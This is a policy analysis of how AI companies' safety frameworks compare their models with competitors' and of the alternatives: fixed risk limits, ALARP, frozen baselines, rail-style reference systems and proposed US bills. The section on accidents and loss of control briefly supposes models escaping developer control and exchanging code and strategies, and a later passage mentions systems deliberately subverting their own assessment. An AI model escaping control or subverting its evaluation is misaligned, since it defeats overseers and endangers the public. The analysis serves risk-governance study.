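The argument also applies more strongly to securing a model's weights than to refusals and monitoring, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one anyone can download. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to let companies consider open models when deciding how well to secure their weights, but it is less clear whether the Code allows this for other safeguards.

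### Six companies' clauses

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since rewritten theirs. The table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Company and version | What the company compares its model with | What the comparison can affect |
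|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | competitors' capabilities and safeguards | whether it delays a very capable model, and how it justifies going ahead when industry-wide risk is high |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | another developer's highly capable model that lacks comparable safeguards | the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models | whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, and how well it must secure the weights |
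| Meta, February 2025 | what would happen without this particular model | whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | currently available tools, including open-weight models | whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search | whether the model reaches the threshold for weapons or cyberattacks |

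OpenAI first decides that a model is dangerous, then considers whether a rival's behaviour changes the safeguards it needs. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider rivals when deciding whether the model is dangerous. The effect of their approach is harder for outsiders to notice, because a model that never reaches a threshold has no required safeguards to lower, so the company has nothing to announce.

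Under Meta's wording, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. So if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, each could say that the catastrophe would have been possible without its model. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test in practice.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025. The April 2026 version, however, says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind's own release probably adds little risk. But it lists this consideration only for misuse. When deciding whether to accept the risks of misaligned models, or of models that automate AI research, the company compares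 the security of the weights with other companies' but does not count rivals' weak deployment safeguards in its favour.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time. The clause concerns a situation where another frontier developer develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, in one of the areas that OpenAI tracks, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has promised. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on five conditions:

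1. It rigorously confirms that the situation has occurred.
2. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
5. It shares information to validate the claim that they are more protective.

OpenAI says the last two conditions are meant to avoid a race to the bottom. All five are stricter than the headline "we may lower our safeguards if others do" would suggest. They still let OpenAI decide what counts as a meaningful increase, and none requires a regulator or outside evaluator to agree.

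OpenAI was still applying this framework when it announced its assessment of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A few weeks earlier, it had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. In its legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. That promise has no exception for when competitors are careless. The document doesn't quantify "acceptable", so the two frameworks may never conflict in practice.

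### How Anthropic turned an emergency exception into a general approach

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, mentioned competitors only in describing an extreme emergency. The company might loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help in the defence, but only in consultation with governments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company otherwise promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

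In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The February 2026 rewrite replaced that clause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it can't commit to the industry-wide list alone. It will keep or improve its existing protections against people who want help with known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. For more advanced models, its promises depend on where competitors stand:

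- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it can.
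- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here means, roughly, able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or already causing a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the case the competitor argument is about. The second promise applies only if there is good evidence that no close competitor has weak safeguards, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the list, but it does not commit to doing so.

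thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a model no longer has to pass any gate before release. For a company in a close race, that is largely right. But a policy without the gate may also describe more honestly what the company would have done anyway. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. On that account, readers had taken the old promise to be firmer than it was.

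Anthropic must now disclose more than it promised in 2024, when it committed only to acknowledging the risk and lobbying for regulation. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

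### What a company would have to establish

Williams and colleagues break the reasoning behind clauses like OpenAI's into three claims that a company must establish, and they doubt that companies can reliably establish any of them.

The company must show that the competitor's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold. That can be hard even for its own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, the company may have only system cards and press releases, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Companies can reduce this problem by working together, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done on safety evaluations.

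It must also show that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some of them secret so that attackers can't plan around them. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from Rowan doesn't learn whether its developer noticed the request and closed the account an hour later. Different techniques can also give the same protection, and Williams and colleagues see little sign that companies have rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work.

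Finally, the company has to show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. OpenAI writes "meaningfully" and Anthropic's old policy used "small", but neither company gave a figure. The company would have to choose a limit, then work out which safeguards it could relax, and by how much, without exceeding it.

A company that is 90% sure of each of these three claims is only about 73% sure of all three if its possible errors are independent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The errors probably aren't independent, because the company benefits from each conclusion and so has reasons to overrate the competitor's model, underrate the competitor's safeguards and overrate its own safeguards.

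### When misuse stays the same

Even with perfect information, total misuse stays the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three for a company that lowers its safeguards to the level of an equally capable competitor:

| Condition | What it means | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | people with bad intentions know about the riskier model | questionable |
| Low switching costs | they can move to it with little trouble | questionable |
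| No complementarity | using both models together gives them no extra help | unlikely to hold |

Suppose 1,000 novices want to break into networks. 600 use Larch 2 because they already have accounts, and 400 use Rowan. If 12% of Larch 2's users and 15% of Rowan's succeed, that makes 72 + 60 = 132 successful intruders. If Larch 2's developer weakens its safeguards to Rowan's level, there are 90 + 60 = 150. The change adds 18 successful intruders, even though Rowan was available all along.

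The competitor argument would be correct if all 1,000 intruders knew that Rowan was easier to misuse and could switch to it without difficulty. They would all be using Rowan already, 150 would succeed, and loosening Larch 2 would change nothing. The harm from loosening it therefore depends on how many intruders are lazy, badly informed or tied to one product. Well-organised criminal groups presumably compare their options. Teenagers who try something on a whim may use whatever is on their phone, and a careful company's safeguards do good mostly by stopping people like them.

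OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. Larch 2's rate could rise from 12% to 14% and still be below Rowan's 15%. Then 84 + 60 = 144 intruders would succeed, 12 more than before, and OpenAI would have to rely on its separate judgement that 12 was not a meaningful increase.

Combining two models can make things worse even if everyone knows about both. One may be better at finding a flaw and the other at writing the program that exploits it. While Larch 2 refuses, intruders can get help with only half the work. If it stops refusing, they can use each model for what it does best, and more than 150 of them may succeed. Two models are never identical, so Williams and colleagues are probably right to treat this as the condition most likely to fail.

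### Accidents and loss of control

A second easily misused model may add little risk, because an intruder looks for the easiest one. But people seeking medical advice don't look for the model most likely to be wrong. If Larch 2's developer relaxes its safeguards, most of its users will keep using it and suffer the extra mistakes. If Larch 2's error rate rises from 2 per 10,000 tasks to Rowan's 3, it will make 1,000 more serious errors a day across ten million tasks, regardless of how Rowan performs. Williams and colleagues give mental health as another example, since a model that encourages delusions or assists suicide attempts endangers the people who talk to it.

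The competitor argument can still matter for accidents, but only when customers would otherwise use something less safe. It then supports attracting customers to the safer model, as in the opening example, but gives no reason to make that model less safe.

Loss of control is different again, because no user needs to do anything wrong. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a disaster, a second model with a separate 1% chance roughly doubles the risk, even if the two never interact. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might interact, by exchanging code and strategies or by amplifying each other's harmful behaviour, though this is more speculative.

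### Three developers and a near-certain catastrophe

At higher levels of risk, competitors' recklessness looks like an excuse because one developer can do little to lower the total risk by stopping. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, so the total risk is 99.2%. If one developer stops, the chance that neither of the others causes a catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the total risk falls by only 3.2 percentage points, to 96%.

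In general, if *n* developers each have the same independent risk *p*,

total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

reduction if one stops = *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The second expression is the chance that this developer causes a catastrophe and nobody else does. With three developers, it first grows with *p* and then shrinks:

| Risk from each developer | Total risk with three | Total risk with two | Reduction if one stops (percentage points) |
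|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 1.99% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 27.1% | 19.0% | 8.1 |
| 33.3% | 70.4% | 55.6% | 14.8 |
| 80% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 3.2 |

A developer can therefore claim a smaller marginal contribution when every developer runs an 80% risk than when every developer runs a 10% risk. Each developer's marginal contribution is close to a third of the total risk when the individual risks are low, but when they are very high, almost all of the danger would remain if any one developer stopped.

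All three developers can make the same calculation, and each finds that stopping alone would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 3.2 percentage points. Those reductions add up to 9.6 points, but if all three stopped, the risk would fall by the full 99.2 points. No developer's marginal analysis includes the other 89.6 points, so each correctly concludes that stopping alone achieves little, and catastrophe remains almost certain.

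A 3.2% chance of being the only cause of a catastrophe is about one in 31, which looks small only when compared with 99.2%.

The example assumes that the risks are independent, but they probably overlap because developers use similar methods. In the extreme case, one hidden flaw in the shared technology has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe whether one, two or three developers use it, so one company stopping doesn't lower the risk if others continue. Shared flaws therefore make each company's marginal contribution look even smaller and joint action even more important.

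The calculation also assumes that if one company stops, the others carry on unchanged. Stopping might lead them to do the same or give a government grounds to step in. It might also send customers and researchers to less careful rivals, as Anthropic fears. These effects could easily outweigh 3.2 points in either direction, and comparing models cannot measure them.

### How other fields treat the excuse

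The three developers' reasoning resembles a well-known problem in law. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, none of which protects its workers. Exposure at any two of the mines is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, because exposure at the other four mines was more than enough. If courts accepted this argument, the worker could not recover damages from any of the companies.

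Some legal systems therefore drop the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and hold each company liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI developers could face similar claims when several models contribute to one person's injury, for example by producing intimate images without consent. They present this as a risk, not a full legal analysis. A company that introduced a safeguard and later weakened it would also find it hard to argue that nobody foresaw the harm.

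Safety regulators tend to be just as unsympathetic. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline or aircraft maker relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. OpenAI's clause applies when the other company's model lacks adequate safeguards, so a European rail assessor would have to reject that model as a reference.

Research on dangerous viruses offers a closer precedent. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may consider the added risk of one more laboratory fairly low, whereas a new virus would bring new risks. But strict public oversight limits how careless those laboratories can be, so the precedent supports a competitor baseline in an industry where somebody already enforces a minimum standard.

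### A race to the bottom

Without a minimum standard, the least responsible company sets the reference for all the others. Williams and colleagues worry that if one company abandons a safety norm, the rest could quickly follow to avoid losing business. They also describe a slower version, in which many small reductions in safety add up unnoticed.

OpenAI's rule offers some protection against a downward spiral in safeguards. If every company had to stay more protective than the one it was reacting to, and measured safeguards correctly, the others could weaken their safeguards almost to the level of the least protective company, but not below it.

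Measurement errors can break this protection. Suppose two companies' models each help 10 novices in 100 break into a network, and each company overestimates the other's figure by a fifth. Company A believes that B's figure is 12, so it relaxes its safeguards and its own figure rises to 11. B then estimates A's figure at 13.2 and lets its own rise to 13. A estimates B's at 15.6 and lets its own rise to 15. After these three decisions, A's figure has risen from 10 to 15 and B's from 10 to 13, although each company believed it was still the safer one whenever it relaxed its safeguards.

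Sharing the evidence could stop this early, because B could show A that its real figure was 10. OpenAI's promise to share information therefore has practical value, but the sharing would have to come before the change, and OpenAI doesn't say when it would share or with whom.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders of these clauses can point out that a company has to choose among the options it actually has. If Rowan is on sale and will stay on sale, the developer of Larch 2 learns little about the effects of its own decision by imagining a world without Rowan. The critics' best examples involve several companies stopping together, which no single company can bring about. This is a good argument when a company is deciding alone, but a poor one when the decision belongs to a regulator, who can require all the companies to stop.

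The duty to stay more protective than the competitor also addresses the objection that the clauses let companies match the least safe developer. A customer who switched from the competitor to OpenAI would still get a safer product, though perhaps only slightly safer, since OpenAI sets no minimum gap.

Disclosure gives outsiders a chance to object before a lower standard becomes normal. Its defenders rarely mention that proving a competitor's model is easier to misuse also tells criminals which model to try. A company could show the details only to governments and independent evaluators, and publish only that it had made a change. The public would then have to trust the judgement of those bodies, few of which currently have a formal role. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgement with limited external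 accountability.

Defenders can also argue that safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and says that tighter security has delayed its research at great cost. A competitor that skips these safeguards can charge less or move faster. Yet OpenAI adopted them during intense competition, which suggests that companies can afford more than the argument implies. Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and prepare a company for future regulation.

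The most constructive reply is that the clauses can serve as offers. If a catastrophe would hurt developers as much as everyone else, each may prefer that all of them stop, and may continue only because it doubts the others will. A developer could then reduce that doubt by publicly promising to match competitors that have strong safeguards. Anthropic's second promise takes this form, but it requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so a single company can block the arrangement by refusing to provide that evidence.

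OpenAI has also begun to look for a joint solution. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described its appeals in September. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since taken employees through three proposals the industry has discussed, and the companies will find it hard to agree on how to slow down together.

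## The case for a limit that does not move with the latest models

A developer can compare two models to learn which is more dangerous, but both may be far too dangerous to release. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical biology laboratory whose security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11% over a year. The risk may have been twice as high the year before, and a rival laboratory's may be higher still, but neither fact makes 11% acceptable. The director can't decide whether to keep the laboratory running without a view on how much risk the public should bear.

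With a limit fixed in advance, a developer can't pass simply because its last model was bad or its rivals are careless. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, write that once companies have seen a risk estimate, they have strong incentives to decide that the risk is acceptable. Setting the limit beforehand leaves them less room to do that. A fixed limit also holds when the whole industry gets more dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk from AI grow exponentially.

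Such a limit can be a number for risk, a level of capability, or a permitted increase over a world without modern AI.

### A number for acceptable risk

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

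AI companies rarely commit to anything so definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it reviewed a score below 25% for defining risk tolerance in terms outsiders can verify. METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. That is a claim about absolute risk, but "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

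Older industries do use numbers, as in the aviation and nuclear limits and the European design targets for rail equipment. Many regulators also limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. They agree much less about disasters. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, an accident with 1,000 deaths is unacceptable if its likelihood is above 10⁻⁴ a year. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels sets the maximum for such an accident at 10⁻⁹ a year, 100,000 times stricter.

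Regulators have mostly copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving. Only a few seem to have weighed costs against benefits systematically. The shipping industry did so by borrowing aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute, such as basic scientific advances.

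A numerical limit also needs a defined set of harms and a defined period. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly their sum. An AI limit that covers only cyberattacks should likewise be stricter than one that covers every kind of harm. A limit on harm within 12 months of release would miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build.

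*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" with a limit for each component of an AI system's risk. It defines risk as expected harm (probability times severity) over a stated period. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) also starts from expected harm, and sorts systems into tiers whose safeguards and responses are fixed in advance. Ten certain deaths and a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths both have an expected harm of ten deaths, but regulators usually care about the difference. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity, which lets them be stricter about disasters.

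### Minimum endogenous mortality

Minimum endogenous mortality, the German principle in EN 50126, starts from "endogenous" deaths, which have internal causes such as disease, as opposed to accidents. In rich countries the rate is lowest among children aged about 5 to 15, and the standard puts it at 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one death per 5,000 children. A new technical system should not noticeably increase even this rate. Since people are exposed to many technical systems, the usual calculation assumes 20 of them and gives each an equal share:

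2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year,

or one death a year per 100,000 people exposed. The corresponding limits are ten times higher for serious injuries and a hundred times higher for minor ones.

An engineer can use this limit without finding an older system to compare with, which is a great advantage for a new technology. But the limit depends on a rough assumption of 20 systems and an outdated figure for child mortality. Child mortality in rich countries has fallen well below one in 5,000, so anyone who repeated the calculation with current figures would get a stricter limit.

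The harder problem for AI is that this limit applies to the risk to each person. If all 8 billion people were exposed to one system, a limit of 10⁻⁵ would allow 80,000 deaths a year. A yearly chance of one in 100,000 that the system kills everybody would give each person the same risk, though most people would consider it much worse. The German method partly deals with this by tightening the limit for accidents that could kill many people at once. Someone would also have to decide what counts as one system. If every AI model counted separately, twenty models could use up the whole allowance for all the technology in a person's life.

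### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit

Most companies use capability thresholds because they can test what a model can do far more reliably than they can estimate how much harm will follow. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving those thresholds from a risk limit. A company or regulator first sets the limit, then maps how a capability could lead to harm, then works out the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

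Suppose a regulator allows a model to cause at most 100 extra network break-ins by novices a year. If 5,000 novices try each year and 2 in 100 succeed without AI, they already commit 100 break-ins. Another 100 would raise their success rate to 4 in 100, so that rate is the capability threshold. With Larch 2, 12 in 100 novices succeed. If all 5,000 used it, they would commit 500 extra break-ins, five times the limit.

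The threshold depends on how many people try. If 20,000 novices tried each year, the same limit would allow a success rate of only 2.5 in 100. A capability threshold can therefore become too lax while its wording stays the same. It can also be too strict from the start. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was.

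A company can change a threshold in its own policy by rewriting the policy. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, academics and civil society should help set thresholds, with safety margins for uncertainty. They also argue that plans for a model that approaches a threshold must include refusing to release it. They compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers aren't allowed to be the only judges of safety.

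MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, goes further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It finds that the companies' frameworks fall short of what mature fields expect of a risk assessment. Those fields deal with much smaller catastrophes and with systems that cannot deliberately subvert their own assessment.

### A comparison frozen in time

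In their 2025 workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen worry about companies drifting towards post-AI baselines. Each new model may then look safe because it adds little to what is already available, while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. For example, 2 in 100 novices succeed without AI, and Larch 2 raises that rate by 10 percentage points. But Larch 2 adds nothing when compared with Rowan, which is already on the market and lets 15 in 100 succeed.

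Alaga and Chen recommend that companies state which baseline they use and be more open about the factors that affect risk. This is more modest than banning post-AI baselines, and a company could do it by reporting both figures. They also want companies to prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which is much harder because no single company controls that risk.

Even with a frozen baseline, someone still has to decide how large an increase in risk to allow. When AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually apply a risk threshold to the increase. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also say it's often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, so even a numerical limit may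 depend on the choice that Alaga and Chen describe.

Loss of control has no baseline risk to hold fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models first and then the risk they add, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. Before capable AI systems existed, none could escape human control, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk.

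### ALARP and the duty to keep improving

A fixed limit gives a company no reason to reduce a risk that is already just below it. British safety regulation addresses this with a rule known as ALARP, which requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The rule goes back to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

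Regulators in many industries combine ALARP with fixed limits. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Some regulators also set a lower limit, below which a company does not have to reduce the risk further. Suppose the upper limit for novice break-ins is 10 in 100 and the lower one is 3. Larch 2's developer adds identity checks, and the figure falls from 12 to 9. That is under the upper limit, but if better monitoring would reduce it to 6, the developer has to add that too, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate.

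Koessler and colleagues note that critics of ALARP call it vague and say it can encourage harmful caution and stifle innovation. Vagueness is a particular problem in AI. Engineers in an established industry can point to standards and accepted practice to argue about what is reasonable, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier AI lacks established standards from which to derive specific safety requirements.

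Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety and law at the University of York, nevertheless propose using ALARP to address a problem with catastrophic risk. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity seems infinite, so no safeguard could make the risk acceptable without eliminating it. They suggest that under ALARP, whoever is responsible for the risk might still deploy the model once reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

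To apply the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, a company has to give extinction a finite value, because if extinction were infinitely bad, even a tiny reduction in its probability would justify any cost. Even with a finite value, the test is far more demanding than it sounds. Suppose the company values each of 8 billion lives at £2 million and ignores future generations. Extinction would then cost £16 quadrillion, and a measure that lowered its probability by one in a million would be worth £16 billion. The company would have to pay considerably more than that before it could call the cost grossly disproportionate.

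Feakins and colleagues make a better case for starting safety work earlier. They criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the finished model. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. A company that followed this approach would also consider changing a model's training to limit its knowledge of weapons, and would keep revising its safety case until it retired the model.

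### When nobody knows the probability

Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against their proposal is that risk is hard to estimate. There is little data on catastrophes, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack and what is vulnerable. Chen and colleagues similarly consider comparison more practical because the true outcomes an assessor needs may be delayed, expensive to establish or unknowable.

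A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to split them among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much a model helps someone conceive the attack, and others how much it helps them acquire, multiply, formulate and release the agent. Assessors who see only part of the estimate would find it harder to push the total towards a convenient answer. However, their errors can compound. If the overall probability is the product of five such estimates, and each is half what it should be, the result is 1/32 of the correct value.

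Defenders of a limit can reply that a company accepts some probability of catastrophe whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes the figure down. Uncertainty can also be a reason for caution. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, one credible expert puts the risk at 0.01% and another at 5%. A regulator who trusts them equally would average their estimates to get about 2.5%, which is 25 times the limit, and could conclude that the model should wait without knowing which expert is right.

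Koessler and colleagues themselves recommend a compromise in which companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, and risk estimates inform decisions but do not determine them until the estimates improve. This is sensible given the state of the evidence, but it gives up much of what made the limit attractive. They also expect companies to consider whether a competitor will soon release a similar model, so the competitor baseline can still influence the decision.

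### When the frozen world is gone

A frozen baseline gets harder to measure every year. To find out in late 2026 what novices could do with the tools of 2021, a researcher needs volunteers who can work without AI, though some may have learned to program with it. Search engines and the networks the volunteers would try to break into have also changed since 2021.

One solution is to measure the baseline once and keep the result, along with the tasks and test conditions. Researchers can also reconstruct a baseline from records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* relies heavily on historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and an expert in the relevant field reviews every scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar approach to attacks ranging from phishing to state espionage. It estimates the chances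 and costs in each scenario as if AI made no significant difference, then adjusts them for attackers who make full use of it. Reconstructing a baseline from records should work better for ransomware, which has many recorded cases, than for biological terrorism, which has very few.

Defenders, like attackers, now use AI, so a model that would have caused serious damage in 2021 may do much less against the networks of 2026. If so, a company that compares only attackers' abilities with those of 2021 will overstate the danger. A regulator could avoid this by keeping the amount of harm it allows fixed while assessing each model against current defences.

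### When a fixed limit blocks a safer model

Larch 2 fails the fixed limit on serious errors, but if its tasks go to Rowan instead, there will be 50% more errors. In that case, the limit makes the public less safe. It may also achieve little when a danger is already widespread. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, an open model that only reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk.

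Rowan exceeds the limit too, so a regulator could enforce it against both developers. A fixed limit is therefore better suited to law than to one company's policy. But if Rowan's weights were public, no regulator could recall them, and keeping Larch 2 off the market would have a real downside.

A regulator could allow a temporary exception for a model that demonstrably replaces something worse. This seems reasonable for everyday errors, because the regulator can check whether users switch. Checking this would be much harder for catastrophic risks, and companies would have a strong incentive to claim the exception.

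The same conflict can arise over whole policies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies racing at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. The figures are illustrative judgements, not measurements. A 40% chance of catastrophe would fail any limit that a safety regulator has ever set, but rejecting the policy for that reason would make things worse if the race then went ahead at 75%. A fixed limit is a good reason to reject the policy only if somebody can stop the race.

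### What the American proposals would require

In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the US Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). By early December members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

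| Bill | Who would test models | What would decide a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators inside the companies | standards set by the government; the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | independent verification organisations | government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | independent verification organisations | no binding federal safety standards, but the government could block dangerous models |

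All three would let the government stop a model because it is dangerous, which is a test of absolute risk, but Hashim and colleagues describe no numerical limit in any of them. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also want emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Officials would have to decide what "serious" and "unacceptably dangerous" mean, and could use a risk limit, a capability threshold or a frozen baseline to do so.

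The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. Checking this would mean comparing each model with earlier ones. The purpose would be the opposite of most tests against earlier models, because even a well-behaved model could fail by improving too fast. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency powers would apply almost immediately.

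The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Neither deadline comes with an acceptable level of risk or a baseline. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own safety policy without judging whether that policy allowed too much risk.

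## Whether a general-purpose model can meet the rail conditions

A developer that judges its model by comparison, rather than against a fixed limit, needs a valid reference. The four conditions that the European Union (2013) sets for a reference system on the railways are a good test of the baselines, because each rules out a way a comparison can mislead. AI companies don't have to meet these conditions, and the EU Code sets different ones for its safe reference models.

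One condition is a similar environment, which for a train mostly means weather and terrain. For a model, the nearest equivalent is the people who try to misuse it, the defences of their targets, and the other tools misusers can combine it with. The table applies the conditions to Larch 2 and three possible references.

| Condition | Human professionals | Larch 1 (predecessor) | Rowan (competitor) |
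|---|---|---|---|
| Proven in use and still approvable | yes, for licensed work | for common errors only, and no authority approves models | Larch 2's developer can't see the record |
| Similar functions and interfaces | on single tasks at most | yes, except for new abilities | roughly, but the design is secret |
| Similar operational conditions | no | partly: Larch 2 will handle ten times the tasks | partly: different safeguards and customers |
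| Similar environment | partly | yes, if Larch 2 follows soon after | yes |

### Where each reference falls short

Doctors and lawyers best meet the condition on track record, because they have practised for a long time and licensing bodies decide who may continue. But a doctor examines the patient, while Larch 2 receives only what the patient types. A doctor also can't see a million patients a day, so comparing Larch 2 with doctors misses problems that arise only at that scale.

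French law wouldn't normally accept a person as the reference system for a machine, so human accident data serve only to set numerical targets. STRMTG allows this where the data are reliable, sufficient and representative. The designer then divides the target among the dangerous situations that could lead to an accident, and among the functions that could cause those situations.

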